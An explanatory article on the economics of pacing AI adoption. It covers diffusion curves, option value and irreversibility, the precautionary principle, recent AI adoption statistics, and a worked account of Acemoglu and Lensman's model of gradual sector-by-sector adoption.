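# The economics of pacing AI adoption: models, costs of delay and policy instruments

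## What does it mean to stage or pace the adoption of a technology?

Pacing the adoption of a technology means limiting how fast people and firms take it up, without banning it. For example, a city might license two hundred more driverless taxis each year. Staging means letting the technology into some uses, sectors or places first and into others later, as when a city allows driverless taxis on ordinary streets now and on freeways in three years. Economists describe both by the adoption path, the share of the economy using the technology at each date. The economic question is how fast that share should rise when the technology may do harm that nobody can yet measure and that may be hard to undo.

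### Invention, frontier development and adoption

Invention is the discovery of a new method, such as the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models are based on. Frontier development means using such methods to build the most capable systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes how a handful of companies do this for AI by running many small experiments and then applying the successful ideas in one large training run, which may use tens of thousands of specialised chips. Adoption begins when a hospital, a bank or a self-employed accountant starts using the finished model for work.

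A policy can slow frontier development and leave adoption almost unaffected, or the reverse. A cap on the computing power used in a training run slows frontier development, but firms can still use existing models. A yearly charge on firms that use AI slows adoption, but laboratories can continue training. The two are only loosely linked, although customers' money helps pay for training and nobody can adopt a model that hasn't been built. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for slower frontier development so that safety work could keep up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026) reports that 44 percent of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38 percent a year earlier. Even if every laboratory did what Amodei wants,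 that share could rise for years, because most firms use AI lightly or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues find.

The distinction between developing a technology and adopting it matters for the choice of remedy. Limiting use by ordinary firms does little to prevent a model from causing damage while its makers are still testing it. The speed of adoption is the main concern if the danger is instead that millions of people lose their jobs within the same two years.

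### The S-shaped curve

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then flatten out. A simple explanation is that people pick up a technology from others who already use it. Early on there are few users to learn from, and late on there are few people left to persuade. The logistic equation expresses this:

dA/dt = r × A × (1 − A/K)

Here A is the share of the economy using the technology, K is the ceiling that the share approaches in the end, and r sets the speed. The solution is

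A(t) = K / (1 + c × e^(−rt)), with c = (K − A₀)/A₀

where A₀ is the share at the start. Suppose 8 percent of firms use a technology today and 80 percent will use it eventually, so that c is 9. Now compare a speed of 0.5 a year with half that speed.

| Years from now | Share using it, r = 0.5 | Share using it, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 46% | 22% |
| 10 | 75% | 46% |
| 20 | 80% | 75% |
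| 30 | 80% | 80% |

Halving r doubles the time it takes to reach any given share but doesn't change the final share. Added over all years, the gap between the two columns equals about 4.6 years of use at the full 80 percent. If benefits rise in proportion to use, society loses that many years of full benefits in this example, before any discounting of later years. Pacing is worthwhile only if its gains exceed this loss.

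Real policies do more than change the growth rate r. Staging holds some sectors at zero until a later date, so total adoption is the sum of several curves with different starting points. A licensing rule that small firms can never afford to meet also lowers K, the final level of adoption, so it is partly a ban.

### Harms, learning and belief

The usual argument for slowing adoption starts from an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the person or firm making the decision does not pay for or get paid for. Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year with an AI agent whose code has security holes, and criminals use the holes to do $3 million of damage to other companies. The firm would adopt the agent, but a planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, would not. The planner is a standard for comparison; a real government knows less and has interests of its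 own. Externalities can also make adoption too slow. If one clinic spends money working out how to use a new tool well and its neighbours copy the method for free, the first clinic earns too little from its work, and fewer clinics choose to go first.

Since harms and benefits arrive at different times, the planner also needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses count for less than present ones. For example, $100 of damage twenty years from now counts as $55 today at a rate of 3 percent a year, and as $82 at 1 percent.

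Adoption is irreversible when users cannot return to the old technology, or cannot undo a harm, once the new technology is in use. If a hospital stops training radiologists because software reads the scans, and the software turns out to miss tumours, the hospital will need years to train new ones. Irreversibility makes it valuable to find out about harms early, and this can happen in two ways. In learning by waiting, knowledge of the harms comes with time, whether or not the technology is widely used, as when a research team finds a flaw in a model that only a few testers have tried. In learning by doing, only use reveals the harms. If a drug has a side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000, a trial with 3,000 people will very likely miss it, and doctors will learn of it only after many more people have taken the drug.

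Time without an accident is also evidence of safety, though often weaker than it seems. We can see how weak by using the hazard of an event, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If an old water main has a hazard of 5 percent a year and has held until now, it has about a 5 percent chance of bursting in the next twelve months. With a constant hazard of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of going t years without the event is e^(−λt).

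Suppose, then, that someone holds a 20 percent belief that a technology will lead to a disaster, and that the disaster, if it is coming at all, arrives on average after 20 years. The hazard is 1/20, or 0.05 a year. If a disaster is coming, the chance of ten quiet years is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If none is coming, ten quiet years are certain. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, weighs the two possibilities by how well each predicted what happened:

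new belief = (0.20 × 0.61) / (0.20 × 0.61 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.13

Ten years without a disaster lower the estimated probability of disaster from 20 percent to 13 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 64 such years. If the disaster were of a kind that arrives after two years on average, the same ten years would lower the probability to about 0.2 percent. These figures assume that the harm could have appeared during those years. If it can appear only through use, ten years without using the technology provide no information, and the probability stays at 20 percent.

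### How fast AI is spreading

The investor Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that AI has no single adoption rate, because asking companies whether they use AI and tracking whether they pay for it measure different things. The longest official American series comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) shows the rate rising from 3.7 percent of firms in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then widened its question from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. On the wider question, the rate rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent by the start of October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

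If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80 percent, that rise implies a speed of slightly more than 0.5 a year, close to the faster path in the table above. This estimate is tentative because nobody knows the ceiling, and a ceiling of 40 percent would imply a speed of about 0.84. Firms' own forecasts do not extend far enough to reveal the ceiling, though their six-month forecasts have become fairly accurate. TechInformed, citing a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that businesses in 2023 expected faster growth than followed, but that late in 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21 percent turned out to be.

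Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the same survey by number of employees. Use among firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, compared with 21.1 percent among firms with five to nine. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts use at the turn of the year at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

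Other estimates of AI adoption are much higher. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but the data cover businesses whose transactions pass through the payments company Ramp, which may not resemble other businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

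Surveys of workers show much the same pattern. In May 2026, 45.2 percent of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7 percent six months before, but it accounted for 6.3 percent of all work hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). A Gallup study that asked a stricter question found that 28 percent of employees use AI at least weekly (described in Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers about the tasks in their jobs and called adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

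Economists made a similar point to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, at a conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. They told him that firms rather than the technology set the pace of adoption and that use is "wide but shallow" (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the Fed's task force on the subject, emphasised legal limits more, saying that health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change" (Brown, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, 2026).

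The Census figures only partly fit that claim. Kent Applied shows that 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI at the start of October, a higher share than for all businesses. Regulation is evidently not keeping AI out of clinics, but it may still keep AI from changing how they work, which seems closer to Andreessen's point. Either way, any pacing policy would start from an adoption path already well below what the models make possible.

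### From a call for a pause to "We Must Act Now"

The public argument about pacing AI began with the development of frontier models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. No leading laboratory paused. Even if they all had, businesses could have kept adopting GPT-4. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is also about development. Economists took up adoption the same year, when Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman circulated a model in which gradual adoption can be the best course.

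On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The signers write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, and that it could bring large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). They call for institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

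*We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) calls for faster preparation but never asks for slower adoption. In the press release, Korinek says that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, that AI may give only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This is an argument against delaying policy, and it is equally compatible with slowing adoption and with adopting AI rapidly while generously helping those who lose by it.

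Pacing adoption is justified only if three conditions hold. First, a planner who counted every gain and loss would choose slower adoption over faster adoption. Second, firms would adopt too fast without intervention. They might not, since cost, caution and existing law already hold many of them back. Third, a policy can improve on the path firms would choose for themselves. A tax or a limit can fall on the wrong uses, come too late, or reduce the final level of adoption when the aim was only to slow it, and the path firms would have chosen may then be better.

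## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible step?

A planner may do best to delay a technology even when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, if adoption is hard to reverse and more information about the harms is expected. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open until that information arrives option value.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 percent chance that using it in period two causes a harm of 50. Researchers will learn whether it is harmful before period two begins, even if no one is using it. Anyone who adopts it in period one must keep using it in period two. To keep the arithmetic simple, the future counts as much as the present.

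Adopt now: 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5

Wait: 0 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

A planner who waits gets nothing in period one and then adopts only if the news is good. Adopting now has a positive expected value, but the expected value of waiting is higher by 2. Waiting gives up a certain 10 in period one. If the technology is harmful, waiting avoids a net loss of 40, which is the harm of 50 less the benefit of 10 that would have come with it. A 30 percent chance of avoiding that loss is worth 12, compared with the 10 given up.

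This result depends on news arriving. If none will, adopting in period two would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so a planner who waited would never adopt and would end up with 0, which is worse than the 5 from adopting now. In many real cases, news is possible but not certain. If research has a chance q of settling the question in time, waiting is worth 7q, which exceeds 5 only when q is above about 71 percent. The same threshold applies if the research is sure to succeed but the government might not lift its restriction after good news. If both are uncertain, the chances multiply, so 80 percent for each gives 64 percent, which is too low.

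Waiting may also bring no new information because nobody is using the technology. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings information.

The result depends just as much on adopters being unable to switch back. Suppose half of them can switch back after bad news, escaping the harm but giving up the technology's benefit. If the technology is harmful, the other half still get their benefit of 5 but suffer a harm of 25, a net loss of 20.

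Adopt now, half can switch back: 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 11

Waiting is still worth 7, so adopting now is clearly better. It is better whenever more than one adopter in six can switch back. Making it possible to switch back may therefore be a better policy than delay. In this example, a planner should be willing to pay up to 4 for a rule that lets half of the adopters switch back, perhaps by requiring hospitals to keep training people in the old method.

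All of these cases follow from one rule. Write b for the benefit per period, p for the chance that the technology is harmful, H for the harm and s for the share of adopters who cannot switch back. If the news is sure to come and H is larger than b, waiting is better when

p × s × (H − b) > b

### Why sectors should adopt at different times

If adoption cannot be reversed, adopting now and waiting are equally good when 20 − 0.3H = 7, or when the harm H is about 43. Now suppose the technology could be used in four sectors of equal size. The benefit and the 30 percent chance of harm are the same in each, but the size of the harm differs. The figures are invented.

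| Sector | Harm if the technology is harmful | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse scheduling | 20 | 14 | 7 | Adopt now |
| Tutoring | 40 | 8 | 7 | Adopt now |
| Medical diagnosis | 60 | 2 | 7 | Wait |
| Control of the power grid | 100 | −10 | 7 | Wait |

Half of the economy adopts in period one, and the other half follows in period two only if the news is good. Applying the same rule to each sector is enough to produce this staging. The models of AI adoption published since 2023 build on the same idea.

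The prospect of news matters most in the medical row. Adopting there is worth 2, so a planner who looked only at the expected value would adopt and lose the chance of getting 7 by waiting. Adopting in the grid has a negative expected value, so the planner would not adopt there even without the prospect of news. That prospect changes the decision in period one only for harms between about 43 and 67.

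Whether to wait depends as much on the benefit as on the harm. When the chance of harm is 30 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed about 4.3 times the benefit per period. A hospital that gained 20 a period from the technology would have a cut-off of about 86, so it should adopt now even if the possible harm were 60.

### Two measures of the value of waiting

The idea came from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that people could either develop or preserve. People can dam a wild valley later, but they cannot restore it once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent.

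Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain future value with its average. Henry proved that this shortcut leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The planner who adopts in the medical row above makes this mistake. The prospect of learning more favours the choice that keeps options open, and this became known as the irreversibility effect.

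Arrow and Fisher called the value that the naive calculation leaves out quasi-option value. The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a short proof that it can never be negative. A decision-maker who waits for the news can take the better action in each case, and the average of those results is never lower than the average result of a single action chosen beforehand. In the example, choosing after the news gives 7 in period two, and choosing before it gives 0.

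Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a parallel theory for firms in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In the simplest version, which Fisher sets out, a firm can build a factory at a cost it cannot recover. The price of the product will either rise or fall next period and then stay there. Building now earns the firm an extra period of sales, but waiting lets it avoid building if the price falls. The chance to invest is like a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the project must earn enough to cover both the cost of building and the value of the lost option.

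Fisher thought quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value measured the same thing. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, works out how the two are related. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting when news will arrive minus the value of waiting when it won't, which is 7 − 0 = 7 in the example. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the best plan when delay is possible minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never, which is 7 − 5 = 2.

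A planner who confuses the two values can make the wrong decision. Adopting now is worth 5, which should be compared with the 7, so the planner should wait. A planner who instead compared the 5 with the 2, which is the most the planner should pay for the ability to wait, would adopt and be worse off. Traeger explains that in other cases the comparison must also include what a delayed project is worth without any news, but here that is zero.

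### Waiting can be irreversible too

Rules that delay adoption cost money, because a government has to set up an agency and firms may have to buy equipment or drop projects they have already paid for. If these costs exceed 2 in the example, adopting now is better. Waiting also means permanently losing the benefits of period one.

The same reasoning can support delaying regulation. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, model a planner who must decide when to cut pollution through a single costly, irreversible policy. The social cost of each unit of pollution fluctuates randomly around a hidden trend, which is either rising or falling. The planner observes the cost, updates the probability that the trend is rising, and acts once that probability passes a threshold. The threshold rises over time, so the planner requires more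 certainty the longer they have been learning.

In the model by Basei and colleagues, the irreversible step is restricting pollution, so the option to wait is a reason to leave polluters alone for longer. Larger random swings in the cost of pollution delay the policy on average, while a steeper possible trend, up or down, brings it forward. Because pollution also does lasting damage, they call the overall effect of uncertainty and irreversibility ambiguous. For a new technology, the answer likewise depends on whether adoption or the rule against it would be harder to reverse. A permit requirement that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it has lower sunk costs than a permanent licensing system.

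Climate economists found the same ambiguity in the 1990s, and *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) reviews two of their results. Charles Kolstad pointed out that if a society invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is small, it cannot instantly get rid of the equipment. In his model, this makes early precaution a mistake. Alistair and David Ulph showed that the irreversibility effect can fail even in what they called a textbook model of global warming, so the best policy may be to emit more today.

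### When learning justifies caution

The two-period example treats adoption as all or nothing and counts gains and losses in money. Gollier and colleagues ask what happens when society can choose how much to use, the harm builds up with total use, and people care about risk. In their model society consumes a good that may turn out to be toxic. It chooses an amount c₁ today, receives some scientific news, and then chooses c₂. Its well-being in the second period is

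v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

where x is the unknown strength of the damage, δ is the share of today's consumption that is still toxic later, and v is the utility, or satisfaction, that people get from what is left. Gollier and colleagues then compare two societies that hold the same beliefs today, one of which expects better news than the other. They ask which of the two should consume less of the good now.

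Better news pulls in both directions. Society will use the good more wisely later, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to hold back today. But future consumption will also swing more, since society will use a lot after good news and little after bad, and people who dislike an uncertain future will want to set something aside. The strength of the push to consume depends on risk aversion, A = −v″/v′. The strength of the pull towards caution depends on prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. Better news justifies more caution today only if

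P ≥ 2A

that is, only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if utility belongs to a standard family of functions. Outside these cases the effect of better news can go either way.

For the utility functions that economists use most, the condition means that relative risk aversion, which measures dislike of gambles over a share of one's consumption, must be below 1. Someone with a relative risk aversion of exactly 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their consumption for life. Someone below 1 would accept the bet, and someone above 1 would refuse it. Oddly, then, a society that would accept the bet is the kind that should become more careful when it expects to learn. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence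 does not settle whether our society is above or below 1.

They also compute an example in which the damage is equally likely to be high or low. When relative risk aversion is 0.5, the prospect of news that can shift the odds from even to 70:30 cuts today's best consumption from 10 to 4. If society also cannot remove the toxic stock later, the best level falls below 2. When relative risk aversion is 1, news makes no difference until it can shift the odds beyond about 55:45. Beyond that point, society might later want to remove some of the stock, so irreversibility alone becomes a reason for caution. When relative risk aversion is 2, better news raises today's consumption if the stock is removable and has no consistent effect if it is not.

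*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, is more favourable to waiting. Its results suggest that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one date to another. In the utility functions of the last example, that unwillingness is the same thing as high risk aversion, so both papers find problems under the same condition.

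This weakens the argument for slowing a technology that people can use a little or a lot, if the only reason given is that we will know more later. The two-period example still holds, where a sector either adopts or does not and only the total matters.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have their own rule for uncertain and irreversible harm, the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where serious or irreversible damage threatens. France's Loi Barnier of 1995 contains a similar clause but calls for measures at an acceptable cost. Gollier and colleagues call the principle "devoid of practical content", though they accept that it can serve as a basis for regulation.

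Option value and the precautionary principle often recommend the same thing, but for different reasons. Under the principle, ignorance is no excuse for inaction. In the theory of option value, ignorance justifies holding back only if it is likely to end. If no new information will arrive, the planner in the two-period example should adopt, but a regulator who applied the principle strictly could still restrict the technology because it might cause a harm of 50. The principle also leans towards regulation, while the theory favors neither side. The principle rules out waiting for more evidence before regulating, whereas the planner in Basei and colleagues' model may be right to wait. Only the principle's wording on cost allows for the sunk costs of regulation, and it does not specify how much cost is too much.

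The word "irreversible" is also unclear. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. A patient's death while a useful drug awaits approval is as irreversible as a death the drug causes. Sunstein (2010) describes one way to make the meaning clearer, which is to tie the word to the value of precautions that preserve flexibility. This brings the law close to the idea of option value, and it implies that the case for a precaution is weaker if the precaution is itself hard to undo.

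Economists who have tried to justify the precautionary principle give it partial support. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich find that it is consistent with the irreversibility effect but has a weak economic basis overall, because other effects intervene. In *Precautionary principle*, they note that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks with unknown probabilities, may strengthen the case. They also warn that governments can misuse the principle for protectionism, for example by citing missing evidence to keep out a foreign product. Gollier and colleagues suggest another justification, which is that the principle may protect the public from opportunistic officials whom it cannot monitor. An official who expects to leave office before the harm appears has little reason to take it into account, so a fixed rule in favour of precaution could do better than that official's judgement.

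## Why can gradual adoption of AI be the best path for society?

Adopting AI a few sectors at a time may be best for society if early adopters might be unable to turn back and each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show this with a model that extends the choice between adopting and waiting to many sectors, many years and a technology that keeps improving. The first version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), came out four months after the open letter calling for a pause. Economists had done little work on the question by then, and it was unclear whether slowing a promising technology could ever make sense. In the model it can, but this result depends heavily on some of the assumptions.

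### An economy that switches sector by sector

The model economy consists of many small sectors, which we can think of as tutoring, trucking, radiology and so on. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one. Its yearly output is Q_O with the old technology and α × Q_N with the new, where Q_O and Q_N are the quality of each technology and α is how well the new technology suits the sector. Q_O grows at rate g_O and Q_N at the faster rate g_N, whichever technology the sectors choose.

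The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Their examples are disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production. At the start, the planner believes that a disaster is coming with probability μ. If one is coming, it strikes with a hazard rate of λ a year. From then on, each sector using the new technology causes damage of δ × Q_N a year, where δ differs between sectors. Damage rises with the technology's quality, Q_N, because people can do more harm with a more capable system. For example, they can produce better propaganda with a model that writes better.

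After a disaster, each sector using the new technology has a probability η of being permanently unable to go back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even once it is clear that pupils learn less with them. In the main version of the model, δ is at least as large as α, so the damage cancels out everything the new technology produces, and every sector that can go back should do so.

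Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one, as in the earlier ten-year example, which used this model's figures. The planner is risk-neutral and values total output minus damage, discounted at a rate ρ. Each sector either switches or does not, and only the total matters, so the model avoids the ambiguity that Gollier and colleagues found for technologies that can be used to varying degrees.

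### When a sector should switch

Before any disaster, the planner should use the new technology in a sector if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output from a year of use, and the right side is the expected cost of that year's risk. The product μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector gets stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the new technology's damage, minus what the new technology still produces. Each of these amounts grows forever, so the formula divides it by the discount rate minus its growth rate. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss that starts at $1 a year costs $50 in today's money if it grows by 2 percent a year, and $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent.

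If α and η are the same everywhere, sectors differ only in the damage they might do. The condition then becomes a cut-off, and a sector should switch if its δ is below

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [ (α − Q_O/Q_N)/(μλη) − (Q_O/Q_N)/(ρ − g_O) ]

The first fraction in the bracket divides the yearly gain by the yearly chance of getting stuck, which gives the largest loss worth risking for that gain. The second is the part of the loss that comes from giving up the old technology. The difference is the total net damage the planner can accept, and multiplying it by ρ − g_N converts it to a yearly amount. The bracket is multiplied by α because a stuck sector still produces something. L rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one and as the believed probability of a disaster falls, so more and more sectors qualify.

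The condition depends on the planner's current belief but not on what the planner expects to learn later, because a sector can stop using the new technology at any time before a disaster. In the two-period example, by contrast, early adoption was a commitment, so the planner sometimes rejected a use that was worthwhile on average in order to keep the choice open. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner switches a sector to the new technology as soon as a year of use is worth the risk. Adoption is gradual because the risk falls and the gain grows over time.

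### The published example

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a discount rate of 4 percent, growth of 2 percent for the old technology and an initial belief of 20 percent that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05), and half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back to the old one. Damages range evenly across sectors from one to five times output, α is 1, and the two technologies start out equally good. Acemoglu and Lensman try growth rates of 2.6 and 3.8 percent for the new technology, based on a 2023 McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth.

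In year 30, with growth of 2.6 percent, the belief in a disaster is down to 5.3 percent, so a sector's chance of being hit and getting stuck is 0.132 percent a year. The old technology is now 83.5 percent as good as the new one, so switching gains 16.5 percent of output. Dividing 0.165 by 0.00132 gives about 125, so the planner would risk losing 125 times a year's output. Giving up the old technology accounts for 0.835/0.02, or about 42, of that. Multiplying the remaining 83 by 0.014 gives 1.16, and adding α gives a cut-off, L, of 2.16. Damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, so the share of sectors below the cut-off is (2.16 − 1)/4, or 29 percent.

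The same calculation for other years gives the best adoption path as long as no disaster has happened.

| Years from now | Belief that a disaster is coming | Best share, growth of 2.6% | Best share, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

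With the slower-growing technology, no sector should switch for the first 18 years, and full adoption takes 43 years. With the faster-growing one, the first sectors should switch after 9 years and the last after 59. Learning affects these results the most. If the belief stayed at 20 percent, only 1 percent of sectors should adopt the slower-growing technology by year 40, compared with 78 percent in the table.

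Real adoption is far ahead of the planner's path. Almost a quarter of American firms already used AI in October 2026, a share that the planner would reach in year 29 with the slower-growing technology. The comparison is loose because most of those firms use AI lightly, whereas a sector in the model switches its whole production.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

By year 40, the planner should have adopted the faster-growing technology in fewer than half as many sectors as the slower-growing one. This seems backwards, since the faster-growing technology is worth more.

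In a sector where damage would be three times output, faster growth of the new technology can raise the expected cost of using it more than the benefit. Suppose the sector's output with the old technology in year 30 is 100. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, using it for a year adds 20 in output at an expected cost of 29, so the sector should wait until about year 35 to switch. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the extra output is 72, or 3.6 times as large, but the expected cost is 233, or 8 times as large. Most of the increase in expected cost comes from discounting. At a discount rate of 4 percent, damage that grows by 3.8 percent a year has a present value of 500 times its first-year amount, compared with 71 times for damage that grows by 2.6 percent.

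Faster growth speeds up adoption at first, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. The adoption paths under faster and slower growth cross just before year 22, when about 7 percent of sectors have switched in both cases. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that there is always a date after which faster growth means less adoption, and that adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. With growth of 3.99 percent, fewer than 2 percent of sectors should have switched by year 40. They explain that the benefits of such a technology, added up over the whole future, are so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces them, while a disaster would do enormous damage.

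The result reverses in sectors where damage would be smaller than output. If a sector's damage would be half its output, a sector that gets stuck still nets half of what the new technology produces. That is more than the old technology produces once the new one is over twice as productive. From an equal start, reaching that point takes 116 years if the new technology grows 2.6 percent a year and 39 years if it grows 3.8 percent. Faster growth shortens the period in which being stuck is a loss, so the planner can switch such sectors earlier. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it would be large lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

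The paradox also disappears if damage does not grow with quality. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) includes a version where each sector's damage stays fixed while the technology improves. Faster growth then always means more adoption, and adoption is much quicker than in the main version. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that growing damage is the more natural assumption for many of the feared harms of generative AI. That seems right for disinformation and cyberattacks, but it fits their own example of schools less well, because a pupil cannot lose more than the whole benefit of school, however good chatbots become.

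### Why the path curves upwards

The planner's path in the table keeps accelerating until every sector has switched, whereas ordinary adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Expected damage is proportional to the belief μ, so when the belief halves, the planner can accept roughly twice the potential damage. Once the belief is low, it falls by nearly 5 percent each quiet year. The damage cut-off therefore grows somewhat like savings at compound interest. The share of sectors below the cut-off grows the same way because damages are evenly distributed.

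Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the adoption path must eventually curve upwards, though it can bend the other way early on if the new technology grows much faster than the old one. (The 2023 version states this condition backwards.) The shape also depends on how sectors differ. If they all risk the same damage but gain different amounts from the new technology, learning tends to make adoption quick at first and slower later. The online appendix shows this for the case where both technologies grow at the same rate and the belief is already fairly low. Real sectors differ in both damage and gains, so the upward curve is less certain than the conclusion that adoption should be gradual, which holds in all these variations.

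### Why firms switch too early

Acemoglu and Lensman next let a profit-seeking firm in each sector choose the technology. The firm keeps all of its output but bears only a private damage γ, which is at most the social damage δ. It follows the planner's rule with γ in place of δ, so it accepts risks that the planner would refuse.

In the paper's illustration, private damage is the square root of social damage, so a firm that would cause damage of four times its output bears only twice its output. The share of sectors that switch is then (L² − 1)/4 instead of (L − 1)/4. With growth of 2.6 percent, 92 percent of sectors have switched by year 30, compared with 29 percent under the planner. With growth of 3.8 percent, the shares in year 40 are 97 and 30 percent. The square root is only an example, so these gaps are not empirical estimates.

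In the model, even firms that don't pay for the damage they cause wait 18 years before the first of them adopts the slower-growing technology, because they too fear getting stuck with it. The model leaves out other obstacles to adoption, such as cost and existing law, so it shows only that firms adopt too early when unpaid damage is the only thing distorting their incentives.

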